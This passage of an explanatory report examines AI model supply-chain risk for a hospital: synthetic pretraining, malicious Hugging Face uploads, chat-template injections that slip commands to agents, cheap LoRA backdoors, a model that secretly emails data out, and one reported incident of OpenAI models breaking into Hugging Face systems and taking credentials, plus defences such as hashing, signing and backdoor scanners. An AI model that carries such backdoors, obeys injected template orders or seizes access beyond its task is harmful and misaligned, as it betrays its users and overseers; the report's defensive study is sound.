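But that comparison came after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, and a network can learn a lot from those alone. So the comparison doesn't show that fractal features would separate sick lungs from healthy ones with 200 labels. The hospital would do better to use fractals as a first step, before self-supervised learning on its own scans.

Medical researchers have adapted the idea to three-dimensional scans for outlining organs or tumours. According to *FDIF* (2026), the earlier method PrimGeoSeg built artificial volumes from 32 classes of simple solid shapes and matched or outperformed self-supervised learning on real scans. *FDIF* describes each shape by how far points lie from its surface, which allows both less regular shapes and textures that change near an object's edge.

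### Artificial tables

TabPFN applies this approach to tables, such as a list of patients with their ages, temperatures and blood tests. It is a prior-fitted network, which means that it trains on many small artificial datasets. For each dataset, a program picks one of a wide range of possible rules for linking the columns, generates rows that follow it and hides some of the answers. The network receives the rows with answers and predicts the hidden ones. Because the rule changes every time, the network can't memorise it and has to learn how to infer a rule from examples.

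To use the finished network, the hospital would enter its 200 labelled patients and a new patient together. The network would then predict the new patient's diagnosis in a single pass, without any change to its weights. Ideally, the prediction is an average over all the rules that could have appeared in training, weighted by how well each fits the 200 patients. Suppose there were only two possible rules, one based on temperature and one on age, and both were equally likely beforehand. If the 200 diagnoses are nine times as probable under the temperature rule as under the age rule, the temperature rule gets 90% of the weight in the average.

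TabPFN doesn't work on the scans themselves. A hospital that downloads the published TabPFN weights still depends on a third party. To avoid this, it would have to run the table generator and train its own network.

### Artificial sequences for language models

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a prior-fitted network for text without using text in any language. Their generator keeps between 8 and 32 numbers and updates each from a few of the others, using formulas chosen at random for each sequence. At every step, eight of the numbers each supply one bit of a byte. Some numbers change only every 2, 4 or up to 64 steps, so early bytes can influence much later ones. The model has 295 million weights and trained on 150 billion of these bytes with four Nvidia H100 processors.

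Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then fed it Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its weights. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of text, the model's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. On source code its loss was 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for the best of three standard compression methods. The model can therefore pick up patterns in text that it has never seen, but its predictions remain worse than those of ordinary language models. A million bytes is only about 200,000 English words, which gives the model little opportunity to learn facts.

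Other researchers train a language model briefly on artificial sequences before training it on real text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated these sequences from a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random weights determines each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. The language model reads the grid step by step and has to work out the rule to predict what comes next. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a compression program couldn't shrink to half their size, since a model can learn little from very regular ones.

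They warmed up models with up to 3 billion weights on 164 million artificial tokens before training them on ordinary text. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads its input. With the warm-up, the largest model matched the final performance of a model trained without it 1.6 times as fast. The artificial tokens also worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The gains on reasoning tests were small. On school mathematics problems, a model with 1.6 billion weights solved 37.9% in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without the warm-up.

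Simpler sequences also help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a small amount of data from tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates and matching brackets. The models then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. In tests on small networks, the benefit disappeared when the sequences were shuffled, so it came from the order of the symbols and not from their frequency. For a similar reason, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares artificial grammars, cellular automata, music and proteins with a baseline of random numbers.

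Models still need real text after any of these warm-ups. The artificial tokens made up less than 0.2% of the training data for Lee and colleagues' largest model, and the other 98 billion tokens came from the web.

### Checking generated data for tampering

Generated data makes it hard for an attacker to tamper with the training set unnoticed. Anyone with the program, its settings and its random seeds can regenerate the images and labels and compare them with the developer's files. With fractals, this comparison would find even one altered image. It requires the same software versions, since small differences in rounding can change a few pixels. Nobody can regenerate a collection of photographs from the web. Vassilev estimates that an attacker might need to alter only 140 of 14 million photographs, and a person would be unlikely to notice them.

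Regenerating the images protects only the generated data. An attacker could still change the generator, although its code is usually short enough for a programmer to review. Regenerating the images also doesn't prove that a published model learned from them, because its maker could have trained it on something else or edited the weights afterwards. To be sure, the developer has to train the model themselves. Real scans or text used later can still be poisoned, and self-supervised learning doesn't prevent this.

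### What it costs

The hospital could probably afford to train its own image encoder. Zbontar and colleagues trained Barlow Twins for 1,000 passes over ImageNet, which took about 124 hours on 32 V100 processors, an older Nvidia model, or nearly 4,000 processor-hours. The hospital has about a twenty-fifth as many images, so the same number of passes at the same image size would take one V100 about a week. Detecting faint shadows may require larger images, which would take longer. The hospital would probably also need several runs to choose the alterations and settings.

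Language models need far more computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 3 billion weights on 98 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour to rent, the run takes about 1,200 processor-hours and costs just under $4,000. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's smaller model would cost roughly $550 on the same assumptions. These estimates cover a single successful run and leave out staff, failed attempts, and collecting and cleaning text.

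For a hospital, the shortage of text is a bigger obstacle than the price. Lee and colleagues used at least 20 tokens per weight as a guide. If the hospital's 50,000 reports have 100 words each, they contain about 6.5 million tokens, enough for a model with 325,000 weights. The smallest model that Lee and colleagues trained has 400 million. Training on the same text many times helps to some extent, and the best entries in BabyLM, a contest that allows at most 100 million words, train on their text hundreds of times. But a general language model also needs knowledge that the hospital's reports lack, so the developer needs outside text or an outside model.

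A pneumonia classifier can use an encoder that only knows about chest scans. It doesn't matter if the encoder can't answer questions or read a report, or is useless on photographs of skin. Training without outside weights is therefore much more realistic for a narrow classifier with plenty of unlabelled examples than for a general assistant.

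## The case for using only weights of proven origin

A hospital that can't train every model in-house can still refuse to download models from strangers. On this view, third-party weights are acceptable if the developer can check where they came from. The recent attacks through Hugging Face give this view some support, because most of them relied on people running files from accounts they knew nothing about.

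### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In May 2026, a false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared on Hugging Face. A hospital might well want the real model, which finds and removes personal details in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied the model's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script called loader.py. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and found that 657 of the accounts that liked the copy had names following one of two patterns typical of automatic generation.

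Another campaign began in September 2026. Pluto Security, which published the original report, found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained no model, and its script installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners missed the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was new Python code. The number of infected servers is unknown, but Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000.

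On 26 November, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that these had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the last of the five on 29 November, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

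All five models were GGUF files, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. Two had a Windows program for remote control of the computer attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that loads the model does not read. Days after uploading them, the attacker changed their chat templates. A chat template is a short program that arranges the user's messages into the text that the model reads. The new version added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake order to download and run a script. Düzgün credits *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) with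 testing this kind of attack earlier on 18 models.

The count of five covers only two tricks, and Düzgün promotes his own free tool for detecting them. Other kinds of abuse continued. At the end of November, attackers set up 3,501 demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories on Hugging Face to lead players of the game Roblox to malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

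An attacker who took over the site itself could even replace the files of makers that developers already trust. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its own software packages were clean, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The investigation was still open at that point. Developers who had recorded their models' hashes before July could check those files themselves instead of relying on Hugging Face's word.

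### Behaviour in the weights

In all these cases, the malicious part was outside the weights, in a script, a template or spare bytes at the end of a file, where a good scanner can find it. None of these scans tested for a backdoor in the weights themselves, which changes their values slightly and adds no malicious program to the file.

Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 how cheaply someone can plant such behaviour. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her social-media post about it. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to name JavaScript variables in `snake_case`, even when told to use `camelCase`. She then used ten training examples to plant a backdoor that made the model reliably write code that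 lets an attacker run commands on the machine that runs it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison. Neither this article nor the summary by Digital Trends gives an attack success rate or names the models, so her experiment is better evidence of the cost than of how reliable or well hidden such a backdoor would be.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test in which a researcher used LoRA to plant the same behaviour in five open-weight models with different architectures. The altered models added malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but behaved normally on every other task in the test.

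Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also says that nobody has a reliable way to detect such poisoning, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. If inspection can't show whether weights have been poisoned, knowing where they came from matters more.

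### Hashes and fixed versions

The easiest check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The most common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one weight in 87 million produces a completely different hash. The chance that an altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and no one has found a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

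The hospital would use hashes as follows:

1. Get the hash of the weights from the maker, preferably from somewhere other than the page with the download. An attacker who can replace the file on a page can usually replace the hash next to it.
2. Download the weights, calculate their hash and compare the two.
3. Store the hash and repeat the comparison whenever a computer loads the model.

The hospital should also request an exact version, because many programs by default download whatever a repository currently contains. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* warns that scanning a clean file doesn't show that the same address will lead to a clean file later. Someone who had requested an exact version of the booby-trapped GGUF models before 26 November would have kept the harmless template, but they would still have had the hidden program on their disk, because it was there from the start.

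The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that hashes also protect against malicious fine-tunes like the one in Paxton-Fear's experiment. A malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it can't affect anyone who accepts only the maker's original release.

This works for developers who want the original release. But many want someone else's fine-tuned version, and they have no earlier hash to compare it with when they first download it. The hospital, for example, may prefer an encoder that a university has already adapted to chest X-rays. A matching hash then shows only that the hospital has the file that was published, not that the university published it or what the university did to the weights.

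### File formats that can't run code

Many older models come as pickle files, a general Python format that stores data as instructions for rebuilding it. The instructions can include calls to other functions, so opening a malicious file can start any program on the computer. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using such files on Hugging Face to install remote-control software. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no weights. It had 108 downloads in three days, and no scanner on the site had flagged it.

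The safetensors format removes this risk by storing only the numbers and a table of their names, shapes and positions. A loader reads the table and copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. Düzgün notes that the standard loader also rejects files with extra bytes, so nobody can attach a program after the last weight as in the GGUF case.

Safe weights can still come with unsafe code. Some models need their own Python scripts, which the common libraries run only if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The false Qwen2 models depended on people turning it on. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats code that runs during loading as a critical security concern for model-sharing sites in general.

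Leaving the setting off hasn't always been enough, either. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports a flaw in some versions of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. If a certain extra package was installed, a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code even with the setting off. The affected versions had an estimated 232 million downloads in six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes similar flaws in a library for image-generating models. In one, the library checked the configuration file and downloaded the code in separate requests, so an attacker could change the files in the 0.3 seconds between them. Requesting an exact version should prevent this, because both requests then return the same files. Hugging Face has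 fixed the flaws in both libraries.

A hospital can reduce the remaining risk by first loading a new model on a computer with no patient data and no internet connection. It can then save the weights in the safetensors format and load them with code that its own staff have reviewed. This protects the hospital's computers, but the converted file contains the same weights, including any backdoor.

### Digital signatures

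A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature connects the hash to a person or organisation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. The maker's computer calculates the hash of every file in the model's folder and lists them in a manifest.
2. The maker signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the maker has.
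3. The maker publishes the signature with the model.
4. The hospital recalculates the hashes and uses the maker's public key to check that they match the signed manifest.

If anyone changes, removes or adds a file, the check fails. The manifest covers the whole folder because a model can misbehave even if its main weights are intact. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) gives the example of a 35-megabyte adapter that makes a trusted model secretly send out data. So the hospital must also check the signatures of any adapters it adds from elsewhere.

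Long-lived private keys are easy to lose or steal, so the tool also supports Sigstore. The maker logs in with an existing account, such as a work email, and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The tool signs the manifest, and a public log records the signing. If a thief uses the maker's account to sign a false model, the entry stays in the log, where the maker can notice it.

Signatures would have been useful in July, because someone who controls Hugging Face's servers could replace a model and the hash on its page, but couldn't sign the replacement with a key stored elsewhere. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that hosting platforms sign models too. This would cover models whose makers don't sign them, but those signatures would offer less protection after a break-in at the platform.

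The false Privacy Filter could have had a valid signature from "Open-OSS", because anyone can sign their own files. The hospital has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept, and confirm that the key or account belongs to OpenAI. Even then, the signature shows only that OpenAI released these files. It is still valid if the maker plants a backdoor or fine-tunes a base model that already has one.

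### Bills of materials

To find out about earlier models, the hospital needs a bill of materials, a list of what went into the product. For ordinary software, the list names every library and its version. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for these lists, now also have fields for models and datasets. The entry for a chest X-ray classifier might give the base model and its hash, the image collections used for pre-training and fine-tuning, the adapter, the software versions and the licences.

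The lists are most useful when someone discovers a fault. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, the hospital can search its lists and find within minutes which of its systems depend on that model. Without the lists, it would have to ask each supplier, who may not know.

A signature on a bill of materials can prove that the supplier wrote it, but not that it's true or complete. A supplier could leave out an embarrassing dataset or falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch, and the hospital couldn't tell from the list.

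### Tests of descent

Researchers can check some of these claims by testing whether one model descends from another. When both sets of weights are available, the simplest method compares them directly. Take a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns from one model and the matching matrix from the other, and treat each as a list of n = 589,824 numbers, w and v. Their similarity is

s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ² · Σ vᵢ²).

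Identical matrices have a similarity of 1. Two unrelated matrices whose entries are scattered randomly around zero typically have a similarity within about 1/√n, or 0.0013, of zero. If fine-tuning adds a correction that is one-tenth the size of the original matrix and unrelated to it, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned matrices is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, which is far too high to be a coincidence.

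A supplier who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this simple version by reordering the units inside a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match. This leaves every answer the same but brings the similarity close to zero. Better tests first look for the order in which the units of the two models match best.

When the supplier offers only a hosted model, testers have to compare its answers with those of other models. Suppose they give 1,000 unfinished sentences to the hosted model, its suspected parent and several unrelated models. If the hosted model chooses the same next word as the suspected parent 60% of the time and agrees with the unrelated models at most 48% of the time, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points. But agreement would also be higher if the supplier had trained a new network on the suspected parent's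 answers without using its weights.

These tests are better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones. High similarity can prove that a "new" model is an old one under another name, but long retraining or deliberate disguise may have removed the traces, so low similarity doesn't prove independence. Even if the hospital learns that its encoder descends from a trusted one, it still doesn't know whether somebody later added a backdoor.

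### Models with open data and training code

Fully open models come with their training data and training code as well as their weights. The best-known examples are language models, such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Both projects also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

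Such models come closest to solving an old problem, which is that a program can contain a backdoor that doesn't appear in its source code. Semgrep recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compromised compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. It added a backdoor to the programs it produced from clean source code, including new versions of itself. flyingpenguin replies that the problem can be remedied by building the same program independently and comparing the results. For a model, this means retraining it from its original data, which is possible only if the maker publishes that data.

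Retraining a large model is expensive. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Retraining it would take roughly 4.4 million hours on an H100 processor and cost about $13 million, on the same assumptions as for the smaller language models above.

Checkpoints make a partial check affordable. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, run the training program on the published data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If there are 100 equal stretches between checkpoints, each costs about $130,000 to repeat. An auditor who repeats five random stretches has only a 5% chance of including a particular one, so it makes sense to always include the last, where a maker could most easily have edited the finished weights. The results won't match exactly, because processors add numbers in varying order and round them differently. The hashes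 will therefore differ even if the maker is honest, and an auditor could mistake a small edit for a rounding difference.

A successful check shows that the published data and program produced the weights. It doesn't show that the data are free of poisoning, but if the model later reacts strangely to a phrase, anyone can search the published training text for that phrase and see where it came from.

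The hospital needs an image encoder, and the check takes much less computation for those. Meta trained DINO, the older teacher-network method, on ImageNet and published the code and weights. Repeating a run of that size should take thousands of processor-hours rather than millions. But a hospital that can repeat the whole run could use the weights from its own run instead of Meta's. DINO's successor, DINOv2, gives better features, but Meta did not publish the 142 million training images, so outsiders can't repeat that run.

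### Known makers that developers distrust

Signatures and hashes can prove that a model came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but some developers distrust these companies because they are Chinese. The issue affects many developers, since Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the newsletter *Tech Extra: The Model You Downloaded*.

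Much of the concern is about data, and governments have mainly restricted Chinese services. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal information. The next month, Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems. Running the weights locally avoids the problem of data handling.

Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, argues that running a model locally protects against threats from the network but not from the weights. An AI agent often has access to email and files, which a backdoored model could use to send data out. Kaplan demonstrated this with a drug-research model that secretly sends data out through its email tool. A pneumonia classifier has no such tools and returns a single probability, so the worst it can do is give wrong answers on certain scans. Distrust of a model's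 maker is therefore a stronger reason to avoid using the model in an agent than in a classifier.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. This poor protection against attack by others is a good reason not to use the model as an agent, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek planted anything.

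In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet could act somewhat like a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive terms, and in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had done this on purpose, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. The harm to users is the same either way, and a developer would miss the problem in ordinary tests that never mention Tibet.

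Critics reply that a model's nationality is a poor test of its safety. AISLE's researcher planted the same behaviour in five models with one cheap method, and an attacker could do that to an American model as easily as to a Chinese one. Semgrep recommends worrying about every model with an unclear history, wherever it comes from. Nationality may also be hard to establish, because a European company's product can be a fine-tuned Chinese model under a new name. Enforcing a ban on Chinese weights would therefore require bills of materials and tests of whether one model was derived from another.

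The maker's country is still relevant. A government can pressure companies under its control, and a maker that runs the whole training process can hide a backdoor more carefully than someone who adds an adapter for $100. A hospital may also find it easier to sue a supplier in its own country. For the same reasons, a European hospital has some reason to hesitate over American models.

Official guidance mostly recommends checking provenance. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI lists third-party components among its main risks. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and several allied agencies advised organisations to track where training data come from, check them with hashes, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. A hospital can do this for its own scans and labels, but not for a base model's training data if the model's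 maker keeps them secret.

Semgrep proposes that independent auditors examine the data, filtering and training of such models, much as outside experts test ordinary software. A maker could then have its data checked without making them public. The auditors would have to witness the training run and sign the hash of the resulting weights themselves, because otherwise the maker could pass the audit with one model and publish another.

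## The case for testing and cleaning third-party weights

Even with a perfect record of where a model came from, the hospital doesn't know what the model's weights do. Some researchers therefore examine the weights, whoever made them. If a test could find a backdoor and a repair could remove it, the hospital could safely use an encoder from a stranger.

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding work to detect backdoors in AI models through a programme called TrojAI. From 2022 the teams also tried to remove the backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't see the training data.

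### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a trigger by reversing the usual roles in training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the images. For each class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (replaced by the pattern), that minimise

Σₓ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|.

The first term is small if the network f puts every altered image x in class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours small changes. It takes a large change to make a clean network classify trucks, cats and ships as dogs, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a backdoor with "dog" as its target.

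Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 12, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 15. The program multiplies this distance by about 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 22.2. The smallest mask is 85.5 pixels below the median, or 3.9 times that amount. The program treats a mask as suspicious if this ratio is above 2, so it flags the class and provides a rough picture of the trigger.

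This comparison can't work for the hospital's classifier, which has only two classes. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so both get a score of 0.67, even if one mask covers four pixels and the other covers half the scan. The hospital would have to compare its masks with masks from similar classifiers it knows to be clean.

An encoder has no classes at all. DECREE, a method from 2023, therefore searches for a patch that gives all images nearly the same features. If g is the encoder and x̃ is an image with the patch added, it minimises

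−(average similarity of g(x̃) and g(x̃′) over pairs of images) + λ·|m|.

Almost any encoder will give all images the same features if a patch covers most of each image, so DECREE flags an encoder if an unusually small patch has this effect. DECREE needs no labels, and the hospital has 50,000 scans to run it on. However, both methods look for a fixed patch, so they may miss a trigger that slightly bends the whole image. Attackers can also design backdoors to escape such tests.

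Reese and colleagues call this kind of search arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models got larger, although it takes a lot of computation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

The programme also found "natural Trojans", faults that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass. If the hospital's classifier has learned that scans from the portable machine usually show pneumonia, the search may reveal that adding that machine's printed marker alone changes the diagnosis. The hospital would want to fix this fault, but it couldn't conclude that anyone had planted it.

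### Statistics of weights and activations

A test that needs less compute looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. According to Reese and colleagues, this works best on small models when the tester has a set of other models to compare against. In large models, a backdoor changes the statistics too little to stand out.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without a reference set of poisoned models. A statistic computed from the weights of fine-tuned language models identified a word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both model types were small by current standards, and the method failed on all 16 models when the attacker had adapted to it.

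Other tests look at activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input. If images with a trigger produce different activations from ordinary ones, a program may be able to separate the two groups. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger to some training images and mislabeling them. Clustering the activations found 72% of the images with a small patch, but none of those with a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

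The result was poor partly because Zhang and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed encoder. When they trained the whole network, the poisoned images formed a clearly separate group. A developer who keeps the encoder fixed to stop the model memorising wrong labels may therefore make poisoned images harder to find.

Activations can be very informative if the tester already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily cause the switch, so disabling them may not remove the backdoor.

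### Scanners for language models

Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images. A program can change a pixel gradually and measure the effect, but it can't change one word gradually into another. There are also too many phrases to try one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples. It then collects strings that recur and tests each as a possible trigger by measuring its effect on the model's outputs and attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

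*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

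However, the poisoned examples may be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing even one example, and would then have to recognise it. Comparing the model's activations with another model's made the one relevant text stand out. The same kind of comparison identified politically sensitive topics about China as the biggest anomaly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it can also find behaviour that the maker added openly or for its own reasons.

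The search is easier if the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the planted behaviour, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that, in adapters for image generators, tokens close to the trigger in the model's internal representation often worked too. It scans the entire vocabulary and raised no false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each type of attack.

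Some backdoors have no single trigger word. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that require several triggers in different parts of a prompt, and others that respond to a sentence structure or a writing style. Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a concept or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger. A clean scan is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of trigger the scanner looks for.

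### Pruning and distillation

If a test finds a backdoor, the simplest response is to use another model. But the hospital may have no good alternative, or may want to clean the encoder as a precaution.

Pruning removes the units that seem to serve only the backdoor. The program runs clean images through the network, records how strongly each unit responds, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. A unit that reacts only to a grey square should be inactive on scans without one. But a unit that recognises a rare form of pneumonia will also be inactive if none of the clean scans show it, and 200 scans may not include a case.

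One variant needs no images. It removes channels, the groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image, if their weights would let a small change in the input cause a large change in the output. Zhang and colleagues tried 101 thresholds, and none gave both high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. In their backdoored encoders, the channels that responded to the trigger often weren't the ones whose weights allowed the largest response.

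Distillation trains a new network, the student, to copy the features that another network, the teacher, produces on clean images. The teacher can be a clean reference model. It can even be the suspect encoder, since a student trained only on images without the trigger has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second version on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked 98.5% of the time when they used the encoder to classify STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Distillation with clean images from the original collection reduced this to 6.2%, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 64.4%. On photographs of house numbers, the backdoor still worked 32.3% of the time after distillation with images from the new task, because it had partly passed to the student. Zhang and colleagues blame this on the messy images in that set.

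### Unlearning a known trigger

Unlearning trains a model to lose one particular behaviour. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this by first making the backdoor stronger. If the hospital knew that a grey square made its model answer "no pneumonia", it would proceed as follows:

1. Add the square to about 2,000 scans and label them all "no pneumonia".
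2. Fine-tune the suspect model, with weights θ, on these scans to get new weights θ′.
3. Calculate the change, v = θ′ − θ, which mostly reflects the backdoor.
4. Move the original weights the other way, to θ − αv, and choose α by testing.

This works if the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities depend on largely separate directions of change in the weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues found evidence of this in CLIP models. On ImageNet, with a square patch as the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 93.6% to 2.0%, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A weight change calculated on one image collection also removed the same backdoor from models trained on others.

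The method hardly depends on correct labels, because the attacker's target label is known, but it does depend on knowing the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues first reconstruct a substitute, so the repair depends on how well that reconstruction works. They report that their models keep over 90% of their clean accuracy in this case.

### Building outwards from trusted parts

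Zhang and colleagues argue that it is easier to find a few clean images and units than to find every bad one. Their method, T-Core, assumes that both the encoder and the training data may be poisoned:

1. Train a classifier on top of the untrusted encoder with all the data.
2. In each class, select the 1% of images that look most typical. At every layer of the network, a selected image must belong to the largest cluster in its class, and its nearest neighbours should stay the same from layer to layer.
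3. Train a classifier on the rest of the data while also giving it the selected images with deliberately wrong labels. This spoils what it knows about ordinary images but not about the trigger, so the images with the highest loss should be clean. Add them to the trusted set and repeat until it includes 10–20% of the data.
4. Damage the encoder slightly by changing the settings that scale its internal signals. Then find the channels that contribute most to recovering its accuracy on the trusted images. Keep the best 90% and reset the others to random values.
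5. Train the reset channels and a new classifier on the trusted set, gradually adding images until it includes 90% of the data.

Step 2 selected only clean images in 212 of 225 tests, which covered different datasets, attacks and shares of poisoned images. For the encoder that distillation had only partly cleaned, steps 2 to 4 followed by training on clean data reduced the attack success rate on STL-10 from 98.5% to 0.9%, and accuracy stayed at about 76%. The complete method kept the attack success rate below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the encoder, the training data or both with the same trigger.

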